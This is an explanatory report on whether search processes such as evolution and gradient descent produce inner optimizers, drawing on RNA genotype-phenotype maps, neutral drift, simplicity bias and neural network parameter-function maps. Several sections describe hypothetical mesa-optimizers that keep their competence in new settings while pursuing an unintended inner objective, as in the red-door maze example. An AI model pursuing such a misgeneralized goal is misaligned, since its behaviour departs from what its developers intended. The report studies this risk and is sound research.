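# How representation and neutral variation affect whether search produces inner optimizers

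## What are inner optimizers, and why can selection on outputs not see them?

Natural selection and neural network training are both search processes. Each produces variants of a system, scores them by what they do, and builds on those that score well. An inner optimizer is a system found by such a process that itself searches, comparing options against a goal it represents internally. Many successful systems don't do this. A plant turns its leaves to the light without comparing different ways to get more of it, as a person might. The question of when a process that scores only performance will produce an inner optimizer matters to both evolutionary biology and AI safety. The answer depends partly on how candidates are encoded and which changes to them leave their score unchanged.

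*Outer search* is the process that does the selecting. In evolution, a bacterium copies its DNA with occasional errors, called mutations. Some mutations change how the daughter cells feed or move. Cells that do better leave more descendants, so helpful mutations accumulate over many generations. In machine learning, the candidate is a neural network, a large set of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A programmer chooses a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. In both cases the score depends only on behaviour, although evolution varies a population blindly and gradient descent usually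 improves one network by calculated steps.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) supplied the definitions on which the later debate is based. They count a system as an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that do well on an objective it explicitly represents. They call the outer search the *base optimizer* and the criterion it applies to candidates the *base objective*. If the system it finds is also an optimizer, they call it a *mesa-optimizer* (some writers have proposed "mesa" as the opposite of "meta") and its criterion the *mesa-objective*. "Inner optimizer" and "inner objective" are plainer names for the same two things. Programmers write the base objective but not the inner objective, which is whatever criterion happened to yield good performance in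 training.

An inner optimizer in this sense is the network itself running a certain kind of algorithm, not a separate agent inside it. Hubinger and colleagues use TreeQN to illustrate what that algorithm might look like. TreeQN is a learning agent whose designers built in a step that explores a tree of possible futures before it acts. An inner optimizer would arise if training produced something similar without anyone building it in. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) extends the idea beyond agents that act in games or mazes to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that predicts the next word of a text.

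### Search, control and lookup

The definition concerns a system's internal process, and much competent behaviour involves no search. The standard example is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in the bottle, although the person who designed it did all the optimizing. A lookup table, which stores a separate answer for every input, can also perform perfectly on the inputs it covers, but Hubinger and colleagues note that a model of this type can never be an inner optimizer.

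Thermostats are harder to classify. A thermostat compares the measured temperature with a set point and switches the heating accordingly, so it has a target of sorts, but it never compares alternative actions. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, an essay responding to the 2019 definition, uses such cases to draw a general distinction between selection and control. A selection process can try many candidates, evaluate each and output the best. A controller follows a single path through the world, sensing, acting and correcting as it goes, and cannot undo a bad move. A heat-seeking missile may use a simple model of where its target is going and still steer by formula, without searching. A chess program is a controller because it has to play one game well, but it chooses each move by examining many possible continuations, so it contains a search and meets the 2019 definition.

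Demski objects that the definition excludes some potentially powerful controllers, including plants. The objection is fair, and it limits what we can conclude from the absence of an inner optimizer, because a system with no inner search could still strongly steer the world toward some outcome.

The main alternative to an inner optimizer in this report is a *heuristic policy*, a system that performs well by following fixed rules for particular situations, without comparing options. Matthew Barnett gives an example in *malign generalization without internal search*. In a simulated moon landing, an agent trained with red landing pads might end up following three rules, without ranking possible actions. If the red ground is to the left, it fires the thrusters in one proportion; if it is to the right, the agent reverses the proportion; if it is directly below, the agent fires both equally.

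The boundary is less clear when the rules can call subroutines, some of which may search, such as one that computes the fastest route to Paris. Hubinger replied that such a mixed agent is still an optimizer, but with an objective that switches between cases. Barnett answered that one can invent an objective for any agent after the fact, and that the invented objective explains nothing about how the agent works. They disagree about what to call the mixed system and where to look for the cause when it fails. There is little to dispute about the three-rule lander, although Hubinger tentatively doubted that agents without search could become capable enough to be seriously dangerous.

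Watching a system from outside often fails to settle which kind it is. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes *Portia* spiders, which scan the terrain and then take detours to their prey, losing sight of it on the way. On the account that Okasha follows, experiments showed that the spider applies a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view, which happens to produce an efficient route and makes the spider look as if it is planning. Purely behavioural definitions of a goal have a related problem. If pursuing a goal means doing as well at it as one's abilities allow, then any system with no influence on the outcome meets the definition, and a stone counts as pursuing cheese. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises this objection but allows that a measure might avoid it by first establishing what the agent is able to do.

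Animal psychologists have a better test, though it requires an intervention. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then use conditioning to make that food worthless to the rat. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting from habit, but if it stops, its pressing depended on the food's current value. The test works because it puts the rat in a situation that its training did not include.

*In-context learning* is a trained network's ability to improve at a task using examples or feedback in its current input, while its weights stay fixed. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues regarded networks that adapt within a run as the closest thing in existing research to inner optimizers. But a system can adjust to feedback by a fixed update rule without ever comparing options, so evidence of inner learning is not by itself evidence of inner search.

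### Where agreement in training ends

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An alternative objective, 1 for reaching something red, gives the same score on every training run. *Deep Learning for Physicists* makes the general point that the inner objective has to match the training criterion only on the training data. The two objectives would give different scores if the doors were blue and the mazes contained other red objects.

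Suppose a lookup table, a heuristic policy and two inner optimizers all succeed in simple training mazes with the same score, and are then moved to a more complicated maze that contains a red object and a blue door. The lookup table has no entry for the new maze and does nothing useful. The heuristic policy, which turns towards red, moves towards the red object and stops at the first wall in between. The inner optimizer whose objective is to reach red things works out a way around the walls to the red object. The one whose objective is to reach doors gets to the blue door just as efficiently.

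The worrying case is the third, where competence carries over to the new maze and the intended goal does not. Inner search is not strictly necessary for this. Barnett's lander, with its three rules, would steer itself quite capably into a red crater. But its rules cover only the kinds of situation for which training shaped them, whereas a system that searches can work out a new course of action when it meets a new obstacle. (Hubinger and colleagues offer humans as an analogy, since people often pursue aims other than leaving descendants.)

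### Maps, neutral sets and drift

Outer search changes a candidate system only indirectly, by varying its *representation*, or encoding, such as an organism's DNA or a neural network's weights. Biologists call the encoded form the genotype, the resulting body or behaviour the phenotype, and the rule that leads from one to the other the *genotype-phenotype map*. The counterpart in a neural network is the *parameter-function map*, from the weights to the function that the network computes.

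Such maps are typically many-to-one. Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues (2020) work through a simple case in *From genotypes to organisms*. In this case, a sequence has $L$ positions with $k$ possible letters at each. The first $\ell$ positions determine the phenotype and the rest have no effect, so each phenotype has $k^{L-\ell}$ encodings. With ten binary positions, of which three matter, there are 8 phenotypes with 128 encodings each.

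All the encodings that give one phenotype make up its *neutral set*. When single mutations connect these encodings, biologists call them a neutral network. Salisbury observed that possible proteins vastly outnumber all the proteins that have ever existed, and concluded that mutation should almost never find a working one. In response, Maynard Smith introduced the idea that working proteins might form connected networks, so that a lineage could cross the space one mutation at a time without ever losing function. According to Manrubia and colleagues, researchers took four decades to demonstrate such networks empirically.

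Movement of this kind is *neutral drift*, change by chance among candidates whose differences do not affect selection. An encoding with many neutral neighbours loses fewer of its offspring to harmful mutations, so a population tends to gather where such neighbours are plentiful, even though every member has the same phenotype. *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk* questions biologists' usual picture of drift as a simple random walk with no preferred direction. Competition can also limit drift. In Tierra, a computer world of self-copying programs, neutral variants reproduced less often than their availability would suggest. *Tierra's missing neutrality* traces this to parasitic programs that need a host nearby, since even an equivalent new variant may find no host free.

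"Neutral" has another meaning, which comes from the geneticist Motoo Kimura. In Kimura's theory, as *Molecular Population Genetics* summarizes it, most variation within species and most differences between them don't affect fitness, and mutation and random drift determine how common each variant becomes. Variants that are neutral in this sense have equal fitness but can have different phenotypes. A grey moth and a brown moth, for example, are neutral if predators catch both equally often and nothing else depends on colour. Deciding whether measured fitnesses are equal requires a convention. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) counts a mutation as neutral if it changes fitness by less than a tolerance $\sigma$, often set from the noise between repeated measurements. These definitions can be used whether or not most molecular changes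 are neutral, which is an empirical question. Galtier (2024), in *Half a Century of Controversy*, reports that studies of protein evolution have rejected the claim that most changes are neutral, while leaving no doubt that drift is important.

Neither sense quite captures the case at issue here, which is two systems that produce the same outputs by different inner workings. The nearest biological treatment is by Schiffman and Ralph (2021), in *System drift and speciation*. They model a network of genes whose concentrations $\kappa$ respond to an input $u$ and produce an output $\phi$:

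$$\dot\kappa = A\kappa + Bu, \qquad \phi = C\kappa.$$

The matrix $A$ describes how strongly genes regulate each other, $B$ describes how the input affects the genes, and $C$ picks out what the rest of the organism receives. Selection acts on the phenotype, $\phi$. Schiffman and Ralph call $\kappa$ the *kryptotype*, because it is hidden from direct selection. For any invertible matrix $V$, replacing $(A, B, C)$ with $(VAV^{-1}, VB, CV^{-1})$ changes the wiring without changing the response to any input.

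Their example is an oscillator made of two genes, of which only gene 1 affects anything outside. Here are two members of the family of equivalent wirings:

$$\dot\kappa_1 = \kappa_2 + u, \quad \dot\kappa_2 = -\kappa_1 + u$$

$$\dot\kappa_1 = 2\kappa_1 - \kappa_2 + u, \quad \dot\kappa_2 = 5\kappa_1 - 2\kappa_2 + u$$

In the upper network, gene 2 activates gene 1 and gene 1 represses gene 2. In the lower network, both signs are reversed and each gene also regulates itself. After a brief pulse of input, gene 1 follows $\sin t + \cos t$ in both networks, while gene 2 follows $\cos t - \sin t$ in the upper and $\cos t + 3\sin t$ in the lower. Although the two wirings belong to the same neutral set, no series of small neutral changes connects them while the network has only two genes, because the required regulatory strengths grow without limit along the way.

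Biology has examples too. The nematode worms *C. elegans* and *P. pacificus*, whose lineages separated about 250 million years ago, both form a vulva, but *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* reports that they use different signalling pathways to do it.

The oscillators are a poor model for inner optimizers in one respect. They agree on every possible input $u$, so no experiment with that input could tell them apart. A heuristic policy and an inner optimizer only have to agree on the inputs that outer search tested. Schiffman and Ralph touch on this weaker kind of agreement when they note that if a feature of the environment that had always been constant begins to vary, parts of the network that never made a difference may start to affect the phenotype. The blue doors in the maze are such a change.

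### A thousand encodings that pass

Suppose that 1,000 encodings pass a test, all with identical outputs on it, and that 900 of them encode heuristic policies while 100 encode inner optimizers. Selection on outputs can eliminate every encoding that fails the test, but it cannot favor any of the 1,000 over the others.

If outer search picked a passing encoding at random, the chance of an inner optimizer would be one in ten. That chance depends on how behaviours are encoded as much as on the test. If the same behaviours were encoded so that 300 of the passing encodings were heuristic and 700 searched internally, the chance would be seven in ten, even though selection would still reward the same behaviours.

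Real outer search, however, moves in small steps from a starting point rather than picking at random, and it may stop at the first policy that works. If every improving route from that point leads to a heuristic policy, a search that accepts only improvements will not find any of the 100 inner optimizers. This is the problem of *reachability*, and it could be acute for inner optimizers because a search algorithm may be of little use until much of its machinery is in place. Gradient descent's updates also depend on how the weights produce the outputs, so two networks with the same loss can receive different updates. Once both match their targets exactly, though, an ordinary squared-error loss gives neither any further correction.

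Candidates with equal outputs can get different scores if outer search penalizes the computation and memory they use. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues that inner search uses resources a system could have spent on running a better policy. Suppose a population starts spread evenly over the 1,000 encodings, and each inner optimizer leaves one percent fewer descendants per generation than a heuristic policy because thinking takes time. Without new mutations, the share of inner optimizers falls from one in ten to less than one in a thousand within 500 generations. The share would stay at one in ten if selection ignored time and energy.

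Without such a penalty, drift affects whether search produces an inner optimizer. In a simple model, a single lineage mutates at random, keeps any mutant that still passes, and otherwise stays the same. If each mutation is as likely as its reverse, and chains of single mutations connect all 1,000 encodings, the lineage will in the long run spend a tenth of its time as an inner optimizer, wherever it started. If no neutral path connects the 100 inner optimizers to the other 900 encodings, the lineage stays in the group where it began.

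## How does a genotype-phenotype map steer what evolution finds?

The thousand-encodings example used invented numbers, but for short RNA molecules, biologists can count the real ones. RNA is a chain of four chemical letters, A, C, G and U. It folds back on itself where G pairs with C, A with U, or G with U. The pattern of pairs is the molecule's secondary structure, or shape for short. The sequence is the genotype. Most sequences could fold in several ways, so researchers usually define the phenotype as the most stable shape, the one in which the molecule spends most of its time.

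In GGGAAACCCAAA, for example, the three Gs can pair with the three Cs, leaving a loop of three As and a loose tail. A mutation in the tail usually doesn't change the shape. If the second G becomes an A, it can no longer pair with its C, so the stem loses its middle pair.

There are $4^{12}$, or about 17 million, 12-letter sequences. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* (Goldbach, Martin and Wagner, 2026) reports that they fold into only 47 shapes. For 20 letters, *The arrival of the frequent* (Schaper and Louis, 2014) counted 11,219 shapes for 1.1 trillion sequences, an average of almost 100 million sequences per shape. This average is misleading because a few shapes account for most of the sequences. At 55 letters, fewer than 0.1% of shapes account for more than half of all sequences, according to *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*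 (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018).

RNA sequences that share a shape are spread widely across the space of sequences. *Adaptive multiscapes* explains that if a typical sequence is one mutation away from at least one other with the same shape, chains of these neutral neighbours usually run across the whole space, and that longer sequences have more chances of a neutral neighbour. These chains are the RNA counterpart of the networks that Maynard Smith proposed for proteins.

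RNA chemistry does block some neutral paths. A G-C pair can become G-U and then A-U by single mutations, and the two letters stay paired throughout. Turning G-C into C-G takes two mutations at once, because the molecule would otherwise pass through G-G or C-C, which do not pair. Each pair in a shape therefore has two versions that single neutral mutations cannot connect, so a shape with four pairs could have 16 separate groups of sequences for this reason alone. Manrubia and colleagues (2022), in *The long and winding road to understanding organismal construction*, accept this point but add that the groups differ in size and that the largest may dominate as sequences get longer.

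### How long evolution waits for a shape

A fitter variant cannot start to spread until mutation produces it. Many evolutionary biologists have nonetheless assumed that it matters little how often mutation produces a given variant. Manrubia and colleagues trace this assumption to the argument that a fitter variant multiplies exponentially, so its advantage soon outweighs any difference in how often its rivals arise. Schaper and Louis calculated how long a variant takes to first appear.

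Consider a population of $N$ molecules that all have shape $q$. Each has $L$ letters, and each letter mutates with probability $\mu$ per generation. If $\mu L$ is small, hardly any molecule mutates twice, and about $N\mu L$ new mutants appear in each generation. Let $\phi$ be the chance that a single mutation turns a sequence for $q$ into a sequence for another shape, $p$, averaged over all the sequences for $q$. The expected number of new molecules with shape $p$ per generation is then

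$$m = N\mu L\phi.$$

The chance that none has appeared after $t$ generations is $e^{-mt}$. The average wait is therefore $1/(N\mu L\phi)$ generations, and the median wait is $\ln 2/(N\mu L\phi)$.

With $N = 1{,}000$ and $\mu L = 0.01$, ten mutants appear per generation. Regardless of its fitness, a shape with $\phi = 0.01$ takes 10 generations to appear on average, and one with $\phi = 0.000001$ takes 100,000.

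The formula needs a population diverse enough that its mutants are a fair sample of what the whole neutral set could produce. This holds when $N\mu L$ is much larger than 1. When $N\mu L$ is much smaller than 1, nearly all members share one sequence, and a large population soon tries every single mutation of it. If none gives $p$, the population has to wait until a neutral mutation spreads to everyone and brings new neighbours within range. If a fraction $\rho$ of mutations are neutral, this happens about every $1/(\mu L\rho)$ generations. With four letters, a sequence has $3L$ neighbours, so each move brings $p$ within reach with probability of about $3L\phi$. The average wait becomes

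$$\frac{1}{\mu L\rho}\times\frac{1}{3L\phi} = \frac{1}{(3L\rho)\,\mu L\phi}.$$

The population size has dropped out, and $3L\rho$ stands in its place. For 20 letters and $\rho = 0.5$ that is 30, however many thousands of identical molecules there are. (If the population is small compared with the length of the sequence, it moves on before it has tried all the neighbours, and the first formula applies again.)

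Halving $\phi$ doubles the wait in every case. Schaper and Louis also found that $\phi$ is roughly proportional to the share of all sequences that fold into $p$, so shapes with many sequences tend to arrive early from any starting point. However, 2,580 shapes, including some common ones, are more than one mutation away from the largest connected group of sequences for the third most common 20-letter shape.

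They then simulated a population of 100 molecules on this map for two billion generations. The most accessible shapes appeared within about a thousand generations. By the end, 42% of the shapes one mutation away from some part of the neutral set had not appeared, and Schaper and Louis estimate that finding them all would take more than ten trillion generations. Discovery was slower than the formula predicts because similar sequences tend to have similar neighbours, so a single neutral step puts few new shapes within reach. One fitted correction factor accounted for most of this slowdown, although shapes with nearly the same $\phi$ could still differ about tenfold in their waiting times.

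### When the common shape beats the fitter one

A slow arrival matters most when another shape can take over first. In another simulation, Schaper and Louis used 12-letter RNA and a population of 1,000, which started on a shape with 1,932 sequences. Two other shapes were fitter. A mutation produced the common one with probability 0.067 and the rare one with probability 0.0015, about 45 times less often. The common shape had a fitness advantage of 0.2%, and the simulations varied the advantage of the rare one. A population that had settled on the common shape could not move directly to the fitter one, because no single mutation connected the two.

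The common shape was much more likely to take over the population, even when the rare one was much fitter, because it arose about 45 times as often. When mutations are rare, a new mutant's chance of spreading is about proportional to its fitness advantage. To take over half the time, the rare shape would therefore need an advantage about 45 times as large as the common shape's, or roughly 9%. Higher mutation rates made the rare shape appear more reliably. But it had fewer neutral neighbours, so it lost more offspring to harmful mutations, which held it back when its advantage was modest.

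The effect that Schaper and Louis describe occurs before a drifting lineage reaches its long-run balance among equivalent encodings, when evolution may not have found the best phenotype even once. If the same holds for behaviour, an inner optimizer that mutations rarely produce could lose to a heuristic policy that performs worse but is easily found.

### Why common outputs tend to be simple

The shapes with the most sequences are nearly always simple ones. Dingle and colleagues explain this using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with monkeys at typewriters. On a keyboard with $M$ keys, the chance of typing a particular string of 1,000 digits is $1/M^{1000}$. But if a computer runs whatever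 the monkeys type, a 21-character program is enough to print "01" 500 times, and the chance of typing that program is $1/M^{21}$. No program that short can print a 1,000-digit string with no pattern.

Genomes are not programs in a general-purpose language, so Dingle and colleagues derive a weaker result that covers many other maps. Suppose we know the rule $f$ that turns inputs into outputs, and the size $n$ of the input space. A computer could then run every input, count the results and list each output $x$ with its probability $P(x)$. A standard code gives frequent outputs short labels and rare outputs long ones, with a label of about $1 - \log_2 P(x)$ bits for each. An output that comes from a quarter of all inputs gets a label of 3 bits, and one that comes from a millionth of them gets about 21. Since the list and the label together identify $x$, the shortest description of $x$ cannot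 be longer than the label plus a fixed cost:

$$K(x \mid f,n) \le -\log_2 P(x) + O(1), \quad\text{so}\quad P(x) \le 2^{-K(x \mid f,n)+O(1)}.$$

The left-hand term is the complexity of $x$ for someone who already has the rule. If the rule is simple, having it hardly helps, and the term is close to the ordinary complexity of $x$. Nobody can compute that exactly, so Dingle and colleagues estimate it by how far a compression program can shrink $x$. With $\tilde K(x)$ for the estimate, the working version is

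$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(x)-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on the output. For 55-letter RNA, $a$ is 0.32, so ten extra bits of estimated complexity lower the ceiling on a shape's probability about ninefold.

The bound requires many outputs, far more inputs than outputs, and a nonlinear map. The outputs must not be ones that look random but have a short recipe, as the digits of $\pi$ do. Most importantly, the map itself must be simple, because a complicated map could have a complicated output built into it. Dingle and colleagues show that without this last condition, a map can be strongly biased without favouring simple outputs. They filled a 32-by-32 grid with random entries of +1 and −1, multiplied strings of 32 bits by it, and recorded which of the resulting sums were negative. Fewer than one in a thousand outputs accounted for more than half of the inputs, as in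 RNA, but the common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. When they instead built the grid from successive shifts of one simple row, the common outputs were simple again.

The bound is also only an upper limit on an output's probability. It rules out common complex outputs but allows rare simple ones, and real maps have many of those. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that outputs with probabilities far below this limit come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are not simple, so only a limited share of all inputs can produce such outputs.

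The comparison is also between single outputs. One simple output may be far more likely than one complex output, but complex outputs may still be more likely as a group because there are so many more of them. To say that a whole class of systems is favoured, we would need to know how many members it has as well as how simple each one is.

Evolution starts from an existing phenotype, not a random sequence. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* applies the same reasoning to single mutations, but uses the complexity of the new phenotype given the old one. By this measure, a complex phenotype can be easy to reach from a similar complex one.

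### Is it bias or selection?

Johnston and colleagues looked for this bias in nature. They took 40,554 natural RNA sequences of 30 letters from a database of functional molecules. These fold into 17,603 of about three million possible shapes, and the shapes are mostly simple. The frequency of a shape in the database was similar to its frequency among random sequences, with a correlation of 0.71. For natural sequences of 100 letters, with shapes grouped by their broad outline, the correlation was 0.92. Natural selection acts on these molecules, but much of how often each shape appears in nature can be predicted from random sequences.

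Proteins show a similar pattern. Many work in clusters. Johnston and colleagues measured a cluster's complexity by the number of different contact surfaces needed to hold it together. In a collection of 34,287 protein structures, the common types of cluster had few kinds of contact and were highly symmetric. To test whether this requires selection for symmetry, they simulated the evolution of square tiles that stick together according to a genome. Every shape made of 16 tiles had the same maximum fitness. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, and the 17 most symmetric ones made up about 30% of the outcomes. If all shapes had been equally likely, one of those 17 would have come up about once in 770,000 runs.

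The third case, a model of the cell cycle in yeast, is weaker evidence. The model has 60 equations and 156 parameters, such as reaction rates. When Johnston and colleagues varied the parameters at random, the level of one key protein complex most often rose and fell in simple patterns, and the pattern found in real yeast was the simplest and most frequent of all. But many of the alternatives might not drive a working cell cycle, so selection could also explain why real yeast has this pattern.

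Selection could also explain these simple, symmetric forms. The tile simulation rules that out only within the simulation, since symmetric clusters might work better in real cells. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) offers a general reason to expect simple forms to work well, which is that what counts as a good form often depends on a few simple physical laws, and simple laws tend to have simple optima. A honeycomb, for example, could be regular because regular cells use little wax, whether or not the bees' genomes make regular cells more likely to arise.

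Both explanations predict simple forms, but simple forms that the map rarely produces should be common in nature only if selection favours simplicity. The RNA data come closest to testing this, because they compare frequencies shape by shape. They support the map explanation, although part of the correlation could arise because simple shapes are common in both sets. Manrubia and colleagues consider it an open question whether selection also favours the phenotypes that maps make common. Such phenotypes tend to withstand mutation well, which could itself be useful.

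The case is weaker for larger structures. After two critics pointed out that asymmetry has functions in the brain, Johnston and colleagues agreed in *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022) that useful asymmetry occurs at every scale of biology. They predict that early ancestors should have simpler forms than later ones, because evolution had not yet had time to find rarer variants, and that random mutations should tend to simplify a form. They cite teeth and leaves as examples. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* finds the bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, a toy model of how bodies develop, but notes that real development is much harder to test. Johnston and colleagues also acknowledge that when many genes each have a small effect on a trait, variation may arise about equally in all directions, in which case bias would explain little.

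### Does neutral drift open up new routes?

Biologists call a phenotype *robust* if most mutations leave it unchanged, and *evolvable* if mutations can turn it into many other phenotypes. For a single sequence, these properties conflict, because a mutation that leaves the phenotype unchanged cannot produce a new one. A 20-letter sequence has 60 neighbours one mutation away, so it can reach at most 60 other phenotypes in one step, and each neutral neighbour lowers that maximum by one.

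For a whole neutral set the relation can reverse. The largest connected group of sequences for the third most common 20-letter shape has about 460 million members, which together border more than 8,600 other shapes. A population that drifts through the group keeps its shape but comes within reach of new ones, so neutral drift affects what evolution can find later.

These numbers overstate the gain. Schaper (2012), in *On the significance of neutral spaces in adaptive evolution*, calculated that the number of different phenotypes a drifting population produces may grow only with the logarithm of time. Common phenotypes keep recurring, while most others are very rare. Sequences that produce the same shape can also fall into separate groups that border different sets of new shapes, so the new shapes a lineage is likely to find depend on which group it is in.

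Neutral routes matter especially if evolution would otherwise get stuck. Biologists often picture fitness as height on a landscape, where a population that only moves uphill stops at the first peak, even if a higher one stands across a valley. Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert (2022) argue in *The structure of genotype-phenotype maps makes fitness landscapes navigable* that this picture is misleading for spaces with thousands of directions. They studied models of RNA shapes, protein folding and protein clusters, giving each phenotype a random fitness. According to Aguirre's (2022) summary in *Life finds a way*, the fittest phenotype in these models can be reached from almost any other without crossing a valley, because valleys are very rare.

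A short argument by Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, shows why. Take a connected group of sequences with one phenotype that borders $\epsilon$ other phenotypes. The group is a peak if it is fitter than all of them. With random fitness values, each of the $\epsilon + 1$ phenotypes is equally likely to be the fittest, so

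$$P(\text{peak}) = \frac{1}{\epsilon+1}.$$

A group that borders one other phenotype is a peak half the time. The large RNA group described above would be a peak in about one in 8,600 cases. Since large groups usually border many phenotypes, most sequences lie in groups that border at least one fitter phenotype.

A map can also hinder search when its groups border few phenotypes. Srivastava and colleagues included an artificial map of this kind, and it had many more peaks than its counterpart with the same group sizes. They also find that maps with few such borders are unlikely to offer a continuous route to the top. Manrubia and colleagues mention similar constraints in the smallest self-copying programs of Avida, a simulated world of evolving software. Those programs contain so little spare code that neutral changes are scarce, and adding redundancy can restore the routes.

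Goldbach and colleagues tested the effect of the map directly by changing it. They kept the same 17 million sequences but varied which letters can pair, using all ten possible rules. For each rule, they assigned random fitness values to the shapes 200 times, and each time started 1,000 simulated populations from random points, with a limit of 1,000 mutations. Under the natural rule, more than 80% of populations reached the fittest shape on average, making it one of the three best rules. Rules 6 and 7 did much worse. When about 1% of all sequences produced the fittest shape, about 60% of populations found it under the natural rule and only about 10% under rule 6.

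The difference came mainly from the neighbouring shapes. Under rules 6 and 7, a typical neutral group bordered 10 to 14 other shapes, compared with more than 22 under most other rules, and inferior peaks took up over three times as much of the space. Fragmentation alone did little harm. A rule that allows only G-C and A-U pairs broke the sequences into more than 1,000 separate groups, but its populations still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Nobody has measured folding energies for most of these invented chemistries, so Goldbach and colleagues assumed that the same shapes are stable under every rule. Under that assumption, they show that the encoding can determine whether evolution reaches the best phenotype, even when selection rewards exactly the same shapes.

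These results are consistent with the long waits that Schaper and Louis found, because a route that never goes downhill may exist but take longer to find than any population has. Under all ten rules, populations reached the top more often when more sequences produced the fittest shape.

### An output is not an algorithm

An RNA shape is the product of a sequence, whereas an inner optimizer is a way of producing behaviour. *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf, 2022) studies a map that is somewhat closer to the case of inner optimizers, because its genotypes are small computer programs. Each program has six instructions, and each instruction combines two true-or-false values using a logical operation such as AND or NAND (which gives false only when both values are true). The phenotype is the function the program computes from three inputs.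 There are 64 trillion possible programs but only 256 possible functions.

The pattern is much the same as in RNA. About 74% of mutations left a program's function unchanged. In a random sample of a billion programs, 109 million always returned "false", while 772 computed one of the functions that Hu and colleagues used as a target for evolution. Functions that need more instructions had fewer programs and were harder for evolution to find.

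Here too, however, the phenotype is only a table of outputs. A program can compute "A and B" with a single AND, or it can apply NAND to A and B and then NAND the result with itself. Both programs give the right answer for every input, so they belong to the same neutral set, and Hu and colleagues count them together. The complexity bound limits the size of the whole set but does not determine how many of its members use each method. A heuristic policy and an inner optimizer with identical outputs would also share a neutral set. Predicting which of them outer search will find requires counting the encodings that run each algorithm, and maps from sequences to shapes or from programs to functions do not provide those counts.

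## Do neural networks have the same kind of map?

Chico Camargo and Ard Louis, two of the researchers who derived the complexity bound for RNA and other maps, later applied it to neural networks. They wanted to explain why networks *generalize*, or perform well on examples they were not trained on. Networks often have far more weights than training examples, so they can fit the examples in a vast number of ways, most of which give wrong answers on other inputs. In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argued that training usually finds a fit that generalizes because simple functions take up most of the space of possible weights.

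Like the RNA map, the map from weights to functions is many-to-one. A typical unit in these networks, called a *ReLU*, adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. If all of a unit's incoming weights double and its outgoing weights halve, the network computes the same function. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, also leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of 40 units can be ordered in about $10^{48}$ ways that all compute the same function.

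### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network small enough for them to identify the whole function it computes. It has seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 ReLUs, one binary output, and 2,001 parameters. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function is a list of 128 outputs. There are $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions, and the network can produce almost all of them.

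They chose the weights at random, without any training, and recorded which function the network computed. They did this up to ten billion times. If all functions had been equally likely, the chance of seeing even one of them twice would have been less than one in a billion billion. Instead, some functions came up again and again. The $r$-th most common function had a probability of about

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r},$$

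which is about 1% for the most common function and 0.01% for the hundredth. If the formula holds for all the functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is an extrapolation, because a sample of ten billion cannot measure probabilities much below one in ten billion.

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated each function's complexity by writing it as a string of 128 digits and measuring how much a compression method that looks for repeated patterns could shorten it. All the common functions were simple, and the upper limit on a function's probability fell exponentially with its complexity, as it does for RNA shapes. Drawing the weights from a different random distribution made very little difference. They found a similar pattern in a larger network that labelled 1,000 photographs, but had to estimate the probabilities there with a formula rather than by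 counting.

The complexity bound shows only that if a map is biased, its common outputs will be simple. In *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved that one of the simplest networks, the perceptron, is biased. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is positive. If it has $n$ inputs that are each 0 or 1, there are $2^n$ possible combinations of inputs. They proved that if each weight is as likely to be negative as positive, the number $t$ of combinations for which the perceptron outputs 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $2^n - 1$.

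The case of two inputs shows why. The perceptron outputs 1 for three of the four input combinations if both weights are positive, for two if only the weight with the larger absolute value is positive, for one if only the other weight is positive, and for none if neither is. These four sign patterns are equally likely, and each gives a different $t$, so the four values of $t$ are equally likely too. The proof shows that this holds for any number of inputs.

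With seven inputs, each value of $t$ has a probability of 1/128. Only the function that always outputs 0 has $t = 0$, so its probability is 1/128. Seven functions have $t = 1$, so their average probability is 1/896. Far more functions share the 1/128 for $t = 64$. An individual function that gives nearly all inputs the same answer, called a *low-entropy* function, is therefore much more likely than a balanced one. Mingard and colleagues also proved that adding ReLU layers strengthens this bias in the limit of infinitely wide layers.

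A very simple function can have high entropy. For example, a function that copies its first input outputs 1 exactly half the time, so it has the highest possible entropy. When Mingard and colleagues sampled random perceptrons, they often observed a further bias towards simpler functions among those with the same $t$, but they did not prove it.

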